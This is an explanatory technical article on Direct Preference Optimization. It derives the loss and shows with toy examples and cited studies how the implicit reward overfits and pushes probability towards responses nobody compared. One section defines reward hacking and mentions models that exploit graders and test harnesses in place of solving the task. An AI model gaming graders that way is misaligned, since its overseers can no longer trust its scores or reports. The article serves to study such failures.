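# Direct Preference Optimization and reward overfitting: how a policy trained on pairwise preferences comes to overrate bad actions

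## What does Direct Preference Optimization train, and what reward does it imply?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains an AI model on records of which of two outputs people preferred. It is mainly used on language models that have already learned to predict text and follow instructions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a replacement for the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score outputs and then trains the language model to produce outputs that score highly. DPO doesn't use a scoring model, but the trained language model still implies a score for every possible output. Those scores can be badly wrong for outputs that nobody compared, and where they are too high, the model produces outputs that people would reject.

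DPO is still used, though less so for frontier models. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists three model families from late 2025 (Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2) whose training included DPO or a variant. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one.

### Preference pairs and the two-stage method

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in a situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt $x$ and the action is a whole response $y$. The training data are preference pairs, each made up of one prompt and two responses. A person (or, often today, another model) has marked one response as chosen, $y_w$, and the other as rejected, $y_l$. In robotics, the two items can be stretches of behaviour.

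A label records which response won, not by how much. To get from labels to numbers, both RLHF and DPO usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

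If two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred 50% of the time. The higher-reward response is preferred 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1, and about 95% of the time when it is 3. Rewards of 1 and 0 give the same preference as rewards of 101 and 100.

RLHF fits this reward first. A neural network $r_\phi$ takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, and training adjusts the network to minimise $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$, averaged over the pairs. In the second stage the reward model stays fixed, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to maximise

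$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained policy's own responses, and is zero only when the two policies agree. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

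### From two stages to one loss

DPO starts from the fact that the second stage has an exact solution on paper. Take any reward function $r$ and fix a prompt. With the KL divergence written out as an average, the policy has to maximise the mean of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over its own responses. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

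This would be a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the denominator, if the denominator were a probability distribution. It is not, because its values need not sum to one. So divide it by its own sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. This normalising constant depends on the prompt and the reward but not on $\pi$, so bringing it in shifts the objective by a constant and leaves the best policy where it was. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when its two distributions coincide, which gives

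$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the whole rescaled. The formula is of little direct use, since $Z(x)$ runs over every response the model could possibly write. But it also works in the other direction. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

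$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What is left contains only policies. Replacing the ideal $\pi^*$ with the trainable $\pi_\theta$, and asking for the policy under which the observed labels are most likely, gives the DPO loss:

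$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The average is over the preference pairs, and $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of the response $y$. This is an ordinary classification loss. Each pair requires four log-probabilities (two responses under two policies), and training doesn't require the model to generate anything.

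In RLHF, training estimates the KL penalty on fresh responses from the policy. In DPO, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the constraint is only implicit, through the reference policy in the loss. No term measures how far the policy has moved on responses outside the pairs. The derivation also concerns optimal policies over all possible responses, whereas real preference data cover a tiny part of that space, a gap that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) stress in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

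### The implicit reward and the gradient

Dropping the $Z(x)$ term from the formula for the reward leaves the quantity at the centre of everything that follows, the implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It is positive for a response that the trained policy gives more often than the reference policy did, and negative for one it gives less often. The implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is the margin, and the loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$. The gradient of the loss is

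$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training steps go against the gradient, so the bracketed term pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1. It starts at one half, when the trained and reference policies are identical and every implicit reward is zero. It approaches 1 for a pair that the policy ranks the wrong way round, and it shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weight.

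The remaining factor, $\beta$, scales the step and also appears inside the weight. At the paper's default of 0.1, a margin of 1 requires the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one to shift by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, from their value under the reference model. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move far from the reference model before the weight on a pair falls substantially.

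### Only differences count

Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove both facts and use them to justify dropping $Z(x)$. As a result, any change that widens the margin between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses lowers the training loss. The chosen response's implicit reward can even fall, as long as the rejected response's falls further.

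The second case is common and is called likelihood displacement. Lambert describes a DPO run on a small Olmo model in which the margin widened while the log-probability of the chosen responses drifted down. Developers usually train the reference policy on the chosen responses before DPO, so those responses resemble samples from it. Rafailov and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper that the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the chosen responses is then roughly $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which starts at zero and can't rise above it. A fall is therefore expected and is not by itself a sign of harm. In their experiments, quality at first improved as the chosen responses lost probability, then declined.

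An example with invented numbers makes the point concrete. A user asks whether two common medicines are safe together, and the policy has only three possible responses:

- A is correct and includes the necessary warning.
- B is correct but leaves the warning out.
- C is a confident invention.

Suppose one labeller has compared A with B and chosen A, and nobody has compared C with anything. The true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1, but training has no access to them. We set $\beta = 1$ for simplicity. The table shows the reference policy, two policies that training might produce, and the ideal policy that the closed-form solution gives for the true rewards.

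| Policy | Probability of A, B, C | Implicit reward of A, B, C | Margin, A over B | Loss on the label | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.05 |
| A-heavy | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.539, −1.253, 0 | 1.792 | 0.154 | 0.30 |
| C-heavy | 0.30, 0.05, 0.65 | −0.154, −1.946, 0.773 | 1.792 | 0.154 | −0.35 |
| Ideal | 0.67, 0.25, 0.08 | 0.655, −0.345, −1.345 | 1.000 | 0.313 | 0.60 |

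An update from the reference to the C-heavy policy changes the implicit reward of A from 0 to $\ln(0.30/0.35) = -0.154$, and that of B from 0 to $\ln(0.05/0.35) = -1.946$. The margin grows from 0 to 1.792 and the loss drops by more than three quarters, yet the policy now gives A, the good answer, less often than before and C, the invention, about twice as often. The A-heavy policy has exactly the same loss, so the loss does not determine which of the two a real network ends up near. That depends on how the network's shared parameters link the three responses.

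The ideal policy has a higher loss than either, because the loss on a single label in favour of A keeps falling as the margin grows. The loss would be lowest at the true gap of 1 only if the comparison were repeated many times and A won about 73% of the time.

### Overfitting, over-optimization and hacking

People use three terms for what goes wrong here, often interchangeably, and they mean different things.

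Reward overfitting means fitting the labels in the training pairs so closely that the implied reward is wrong elsewhere. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) applies the term to reward models, whose loss on held-out pairs can start to worsen after one pass through the data. Its smallest example has three options with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. The data contain a thousand comparisons between the first and second options, but only one between the first and third. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third option has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the best-fitting reward puts it infinitely far above the first, and a policy trained to maximise that reward will pick it.

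Over-optimization is the stage of training at which the objective keeps improving while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it for separate reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, in which over-optimization is the regime where more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. A proxy is the measurable stand-in that training optimises.

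Overfitting and over-optimization can occur separately. In *Lecture 9* of the same course, Lambert points out that an overfitted model does worse on held-out examples of the task it trained on. An over-optimized policy can keep improving even on the reward model's held-out scores, because the flaw is in the reward model itself. The two problems are harder to distinguish in DPO, since the reward and the policy are the same network and there is no separate score to monitor. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues asked how over-optimization would appear in DPO and whether a slight late dip in their own dialogue results was an example of it, but left both questions open.

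Reward hacking is the broadest of the three terms. It generally means scoring well on a proxy reward but poorly on the true one, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses it this way. Gao and colleagues treat over-optimization of reward models as a special case. People now often use the term for models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

Some formal definitions of reward hacking are much stricter than others. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, which is true of almost every imperfect proxy. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) is stricter because it requires that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and that optimising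 the proxy produce a worse policy than that base.

With the reference policy as the base, the C-heavy policy above does worse than the base (−0.35 against 0.05). But it fails the other half of the test, because its implicit reward correlates negatively with the true reward on the reference policy's responses. "Overfitting" is the better term because the implicit reward fits its one label but is wrong about C.

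### Overestimating reward without a reward model

An implicit reward of zero means only that the policy gives a response the same probability as the reference policy does, so a reward can be "too high" only relative to that of another response to the same prompt. A DPO-trained policy can overestimate reward in two ways.

The margin on a training pair can be too large. The true reward gap between A and B is 1, which means that 73% of people prefer A to B. Both the A-heavy and the C-heavy policy imply a gap of 1.792, or 86%. They rank A above B correctly, but they overstate the preference for A and produce B less often than they should.

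The reward can also be too high for an out-of-distribution action, one unlike anything in the pairs. C's true reward is 2 below A's, but the C-heavy policy places it 0.93 above. Even the A-heavy policy places it only 0.54 below, because no label pushed it down. In RLHF, this kind of error does harm once the policy learns to produce the overrated response. DPO needs no separate step for this, because a higher implicit reward for C means a higher probability of C.

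The margin between A and B does not determine the reward for C. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.256, 0.094 and 0.650 has the right margin of 1 between A and B, but it produces C, the invented answer, about two times in three.

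## Why does the implied reward grow without limit on the training pairs?

In the medicines example, the true reward gap between A and B was 1, but training on a single label in favour of A raised the fitted margin to 1.792. Longer training would raise it further, because the label would be the same whether the preference was mild or certain.

Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B. Under the Bradley-Terry model the true reward gap is then $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. If many people label the pair and 70% of them choose A, the average loss at a margin of $m$ is

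$$-0.7\ln\sigma(m) - 0.3\ln\sigma(-m)$$

and its minimum is at $m = 0.85$. Past that point, the labels for B raise the loss faster than the labels for A lower it. A finite best reward exists, as *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, whenever the true preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

Preference datasets usually contain only one label per pair, though. If that labeller chooses A, the observed win rate is 100%, the second term disappears, and the loss is $-\ln\sigma(m)$, which keeps falling towards zero as $m$ grows and never reaches it. (Three times in ten the labeller chooses B, and the margin heads for infinity in the wrong direction.)

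| Margin, A over B | Implied share preferring A | Loss on the single label | Average loss on new labels, 70% for A | Gradient weight | Training time to get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.357 | 0.611 | 0.30 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.613 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 1.507 | 0.0067 | 152 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 3.000 | 0.000045 | 22,035 |

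The last column assumes that the margin grows at a rate equal to the gradient weight, which gives a time of $m + e^m - 1$ in arbitrary units. Each further unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before, so growth becomes very slow but never stops. The slowdown can be weaker in real runs, since common optimizers such as Adam rescale gradients by their recent size. Real training ends after a few passes through the data, so the margins are finite, but their final size depends on when training stops, and 0.85 is not a special value for the loss.

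A network has to fit all its pairs at once, so conflicts between pairs could in principle limit the margins. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) describe a case where the margins grow without limit. They approximate the network's log-probabilities as linear in its parameters, which turns DPO into logistic regression. If some direction in parameter space widens every margin at once, training eventually moves the parameters in the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, and it never stops. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reach a similar result without the linear approximation. If a policy's raw scores rank the chosen response first in every pair, multiplying those scores by an ever larger constant increases every margin without limit. A model with billions of parameters and tens of thousands of training pairs can plausibly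 meet either condition.

Sasaki and Sato also added up the gradient weight that each of 1,000 pairs received during DPO training. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the top 10% of pairs by weight accounted for 12% of the total after one pass through the data and 52% after three. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, their share rose from 11% to 44%. So most pairs soon had margins large enough that the gradient did little to increase them further. This fits the account above, although three passes can't show what happens in the limit.

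Mohri and Zhong regard large margins as useful because their bound on ranking errors tightens as the margins grow. That seems right if the goal is only to rank responses. But a DPO-trained policy also has to generate them, so the size of the margin matters too. A margin of 10 on a 70% preference ranks the two responses correctly, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it shifts the odds between them by a factor of $e^{100}$.

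### Why the KL penalty stops binding

DPO's derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty, so one might expect a large enough $\beta$ to keep the policy near the reference whatever the labels are. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this fails when preferences are certain or nearly so. They write the objective in a more general form:

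$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $p(y \succ y')$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$, $\mu$ is the policy that generated the responses in the dataset, and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, choosing $\Psi(q) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ gives the same best policy as RLHF and DPO. This function converts preference probabilities into reward gaps and has no upper limit. Raising the preference probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the reward gap, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

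With only two responses and a reward gap of $\Delta$, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

With a heavy penalty, $\beta = 10$, and a reference policy that gives A and B equally often, the best policy gives A 52% of the time if 70% of people prefer A. At 99% it gives A 61% of the time, and at 99.9999% it gives A 80% of the time. If everyone prefers A, the reward gap $\Delta$ is infinite and the best policy never gives B, for this or any other finite $\beta$. This is because the penalty for moving all the probability to A is only $\beta\ln 2$, which an infinite reward gap outweighs.

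Small samples of comparisons are often unanimous even when people disagree about which response is better, as they usually do. Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that 80% of people prefer. It wins three comparisons out of three about half the time, and when it does, DPO treats the preference as certain.

The argument was tested on a toy problem with three responses, where each pair was compared once and $a$ beat $b$ and $c$, and $b$ beat $c$. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on $a$ at every value of $\beta$ tested.

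The claim that $\beta$ makes no difference applies to where training ends if it runs long enough. In a finite run $\beta$ matters, because a larger $\beta$ means a smaller shift in the odds for the same margin. This is consistent with *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), which finds that DPO needs a large $\beta$ to avoid overfitting, but that this leads to high bias.

### IPO: a squared loss with a finite target

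Azar and colleagues' remedy is to choose a $\Psi$ that is bounded. The simplest choice, $\Psi(q) = q$, gives Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). The reward of a response is now its average win rate against responses from $\mu$, written $w(y)$, which can't exceed 1. The closed-form solution from the DPO derivation applies again, and taking the ratio of two responses removes the normalising constant:

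$$h(y,y') = \ln\frac{\pi^*(y)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}{\pi^*(y')\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \frac{w(y)-w(y')}{\beta}$$

One could train a policy by minimising the squared difference between the two sides, except that nobody knows the win rates. Azar and colleagues prove that a single label can stand in for them. If the two responses are independent draws from $\mu$, replacing $w(y) - w(y')$ with 1 when $y$ won and 0 when it lost changes the average loss only by a constant. Each labelled pair enters the average twice, once in each order, and contributes

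$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(h - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\big)^2 + h^2\Big] = \Big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \text{constant}$$

where $h$ is now short for $h(y_w,y_l)$ under the policy in training. Dropping the constant gives the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(h(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right]$$

The margin is $\beta h$, so the IPO loss is minimized when the margin is exactly 0.5 on every pair. Gradient descent widens the margin when it is below 0.5 and narrows it when it is above. $\beta$ sets how far the probabilities must move to produce that margin. Suppose there are two responses, one is always preferred, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. IPO then gives the preferred response a probability of 51% at $\beta = 10$, 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.1$.

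IPO limits the damage from a single label, but it doesn't recover the true reward gap. If 70% of many labels favour A, the IPO margin settles at $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$, while the Bradley-Terry gap is 0.85. With only one label, favouring A, the margin settles at 0.5, as it would if everyone preferred A.

The fixed target can also be too small to correct the reference policy, according to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). At $\beta = 0.1$, if the reference gives the rejected response more than 148 times as often as the chosen one, a perfect IPO fit leaves the rejected response more likely. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) found that adding a label can shrink the reward gap it supports. If the labels put $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$, IPO makes the implied reward of $a$ 1.0 higher than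 that of $c$. Adding a third label that puts $a$ above $c$ shrinks this gap to 0.67, because all three pairs now have the same target of 0.5.

Controlling the ratio within a pair also does not keep the whole policy close to the reference. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), training on helpfulness and harmlessness preferences with either DPO or IPO significantly worsened results on unrelated tests of common sense and mathematics.

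### Minima that lose the chosen response

In extreme cases, likelihood displacement can remove almost all of the chosen response's probability. Fisch and colleagues analyse the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a free parameter for every response. They prove that the DPO loss reaches its lowest possible value whenever the policy gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response any probability above zero, even one in a billion. This condition doesn't depend on $\beta$, which affects only how quickly training reaches the minimum.

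In the medicines example with $\beta = 1$, suppose a policy gives A, the correct answer with its warning, a probability of 0.001 and B a probability of 0.000001. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to C, the invented answer that was not in any comparison. The margin between A and B is $\ln 1000 = 6.9$, and the loss is 0.001. This is lower than the loss of 0.154 for the A-heavy policy, which gave the correct answer 60% of the time.

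To see whether training finds such minima, Fisch and colleagues also follow gradient descent in a bag-of-words model, where the probability of a response depends only on how often it contains each word. For example, the chosen response might be "yes with food" and the rejected one "yes with alcohol", with the four words equally likely at the start. The shared words cancel, so each step raises the score of "food" and lowers that of "alcohol". The probability of the chosen response starts at 1.6%, rises to 2.1% when the score of "food" has gone up by 1, and falls to 0.2% when the score has gone up by 3. By that point the model writes "food food food" 75% of the time.

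Fisch and colleagues prove that in this model an upper bound on the chosen response's probability never rises during training, and that the chosen response's probability falls faster when the two responses are similar. This makes early stopping an awkward remedy, because stopping early enough to protect near-identical pairs can leave the others underfitted. Unlike this model, real language models choose each word based on the previous ones, so the example shows that training can reach a degenerate solution but not how often it does.

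### Doesn't an ordinary reward model minimise the same loss?

In theory, RLHF's separate reward model does not protect against this overfitting. One label can drive its reward gap towards infinity too, as in the three-option example from Zhu and colleagues. They prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a problem of this kind in which, at least 9% of the time, the fully fitted reward model's expected loss on new comparisons is arbitrarily higher than the true reward's. Azar and colleagues also prove that when the reward loss has a finite minimum, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy, even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

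Training a separate reward model probably helps in practice, which Azar and colleagues attribute to developers underfitting it. Developers regularise the reward model and often stop training after one pass through the data. Suppose the fitted reward gap between A and B is then 3. The second stage keeps this gap fixed, and its best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by $e^{3/\beta}$. If this change is too large, a developer can raise $\beta$ and rerun the second stage with the same reward model. DPO has no separate policy stage to rerun. Developers can and do stop DPO early, but this fixes the policy and the reward at the same time.

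A lemma in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows that any policy is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective for its own implicit reward, provided it gives no response that has zero probability under the reference policy. A DPO-trained policy therefore always balances reward against divergence from the reference optimally, but for a reward that training has inflated, which makes a large divergence optimal.

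The second stage also measures the KL divergence on the policy's own responses. If the policy starts to produce a response that the reference almost never would, that response appears in the samples with a large $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and the penalty lowers its probability. DPO draws no samples, so it has no such check. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that RLHF can always keep this divergence bounded, whereas DPO and IPO can produce policies with infinite divergence from the reference when the data miss some responses.

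The second stage can't correct the reward model, because its penalty only measures how far the policy is from the reference. The penalty is weak against bad responses that the reference already gives fairly often. In the medicines example, the reference gives C 30% of the time, so the penalty for moving all the probability to C is only $1.2\beta$. If a reward model wrongly gave C a reward 3 higher than A's, and gave A a reward 1 higher than B's, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ would give C 93% of the time, even with the penalty.

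### Matching a finite reward instead

Fisch and colleagues' method, reward model distillation, keeps the finite reward but drops the reinforcement learning. They train an explicit reward model $r$, score the responses in the dataset once, and then train the policy so that its implicit reward reproduces the differences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2) - [\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)]\big)^2\Big]$$

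If the reward model places A 0.85 above B, the loss is lowest when the margin is 0.85, so training does not push it higher. IPO is the special case in which every pair has the same target. Fisch and colleagues prove that when the pairs cover every possible response, the policy that minimizes this loss also maximizes the RLHF objective for $r$. Real pairs cover very few responses, and without sampling the loss still does not constrain the rest.

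The target is only as good as the reward model, so they also propose using several. They aim to maximize the policy's improvement over the reference, as measured by the reward model that gives the lowest improvement. In practice, training matches the policy to the reward model it already fits best and adds a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. A small set may not contain a good reward model, but with a very varied set, almost any departure from the reference will score badly under at least one model.

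To test this, Fisch and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, starting from PaLM 2 XS, a small Google language model. They first trained an "oracle" reward model on human preferences and relabelled all the data with it, to score the results against a known standard. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs where the lengths clearly differed. They built seven training sets of 30,000 pairs, in which the share of pairs won by the longer summary ranged from 20% to 80%. The sets that favoured short summaries were the hard cases because their bias was the opposite of the oracle's.

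Every method improved on the starting model at every level of bias. Where longer summaries won half the time or less, all the distillation variants beat both DPO and IPO, and the version with five reward models generally did best. Where longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. Adding only the KL penalty to ordinary DPO gave no benefit over the distillation methods. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* gives a theoretical example in which a closely related combination, DPO plus ordinary training on example responses, also fails.

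These results are better evidence about biased labels than about unlimited margins. Fisch and colleagues used validation data to select among trained policies and to choose $\beta$ from values between 0.01 and 100, so the DPO policies they compared were not ones whose margins had been left to grow unchecked. The five reward models also had an advantage that would be hard to reproduce, because they knew that length was the problem and trained each model on a subset with a different length bias. When they instead built the set of reward models from successive checkpoints of one model, they saw no gain.

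On Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no added bias, the differences were small. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the policy distilled from several reward models beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, and DPO beat it 64.2% of the time. When the two were compared directly, the distilled policy won 49.7% of the time and DPO won 46.9%; the rest were ties. In the direct comparison between DPO and the policy distilled from a single reward model, each won 48.2% of the time.

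## Why does probability move to responses that nobody compared?

If training halves the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, the margin and the DPO loss stay the same. But probabilities sum to one, so the lost probability goes to other responses to the same prompt, which the loss doesn't include.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination and trace it to a regulariser that DPO applies too narrowly. Writing $m$ for the margin, the loss on one pair splits exactly into

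$$-\ln\sigma(m) = -\frac{m}{2} + \mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12\,\|\,\sigma(m)\big) + \ln 2$$

The first term falls as the margin widens. The second is the KL divergence between a fair coin toss and the preference that the policy implies, and it pulls the margin back towards zero. It has the same value whichever response won, so it needs no label and could in principle cover any two responses to a prompt, but DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs. Guo and colleagues prove that if the second term covered all pairs of responses, any optimal policy would multiply the reference probability of every uncompared response by the same factor. Responses that won more often than they lost would get a larger factor, and those that lost more often would get a smaller one.

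In the medicines example, the C-heavy policy multiplied the reference probabilities of A, B and the uncompared C by 0.86, 0.14 and 2.17, respectively. With the full KL term, C's factor would have to lie between those of A and B.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) reach a similar diagnosis in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. DPO's derivation starts from a KL penalty over all responses, but they prove that the same loss follows from an objective that penalises only the responses in the pairs. Under that second objective, moving probability to an uncompared response adds no penalty. If $t$ is the factor by which training changes a compared response's probability, that response contributes $t\ln t$ to the penalty, weighted by its reference probability. This is lowest at $t = 1/e$, about 0.37. So if some uncompared response has a reward at least as high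 as every compared one, the optimal policy cuts all the compared responses, including the chosen one, to at most 37% of their reference probability. This condition is easy to meet, because a prompt usually has two compared responses and a vast number of uncompared ones. However, the result describes optimal policies under the second objective only, and doesn't show that training reaches them.

### Infinitely many equally good policies

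Rafailov and colleagues (2024) describe the problem with linear algebra, using a comparison matrix $Q$ that has one row for each preference pair and one column for each combination of a prompt and a response. Each row contains $+1$ in the column of the chosen response, $-1$ in the column of the rejected one, and zeros elsewhere. If $w$ is the vector of log-ratios $\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, then $\beta Qw$ lists every pair's margin, and the loss depends on the policy only through $Qw$. The null space of $Q$ is the set of vectors $u$ with $Qu = 0$. Adding one of them to $w$ changes the policy without changing any of the margins.

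Real datasets have far fewer pairs than there are possible responses, so the null space is enormous. Not every vector in it is usable, because the result must still be a probability distribution. Their Proposition 1 gives two conditions:

1. The null space contains a nonzero vector that changes only responses in the data.
2. Every prompt has at least one possible response that is not in the data.

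If both conditions hold, the loss has infinitely many minima that give probability to out-of-distribution responses. The proof starts from any minimum and adds a vector $u$ that satisfies condition 1 and has at least one negative entry. This lowers the probability of some compared response without changing the loss, but the probabilities may no longer sum to one. The proof then adds a second vector $v$, which changes only the probabilities of uncompared responses and is sized to bring the total back to one. The columns of $Q$ for these responses contain only zeros, so $v$ doesn't change the loss either.

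DPO always meets condition 1, because the two responses in a pair share a prompt. If we subtract the same amount from the log-probability of every compared response to that prompt, the $+1$ and $-1$ in each row cancel. Rafailov and colleagues regard this condition as the harder one and suggest contradictory labels as a way to meet it. Those labels aren't needed for that, but they give the loss a minimum at a finite margin. A single unopposed label gives no such minimum, but the same subtraction is possible at every margin.

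Their example has one prompt and three actions. One label puts $y_1$ above $y_2$, another puts $y_2$ above $y_1$, and $y_3$ appears in no comparison:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability. The total loss, $-\ln\sigma(m) - \ln\sigma(-m)$, is lowest at $m = 0$, where the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) does this. So do policies that give $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal but vanishing probability, and their limit is (0, 0, 1), which always takes the action that nobody judged. Starting from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the proof's two steps subtract $\ln 2$ from the first two log-probabilities and add $\ln 3$ to the third. The result is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), which has the same margin and loss.

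The problem goes away if the comparisons cover every response, because there is then no uncompared response for probability to move to. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has exactly one optimal policy when it has unlimited comparisons among a fixed list of responses.

### One preference pair in a tree

Proposition 1 shows that bad minima exist, but it doesn't show that training reaches them. To see where training leads, Rafailov and colleagues built an environment small enough that they could track the probability of every path. The environment is a tree in which the policy chooses among three actions at each of three steps, which makes 27 possible paths. The policy is a recurrent neural network that chooses each action based on the path so far, much as a language model chooses each word.

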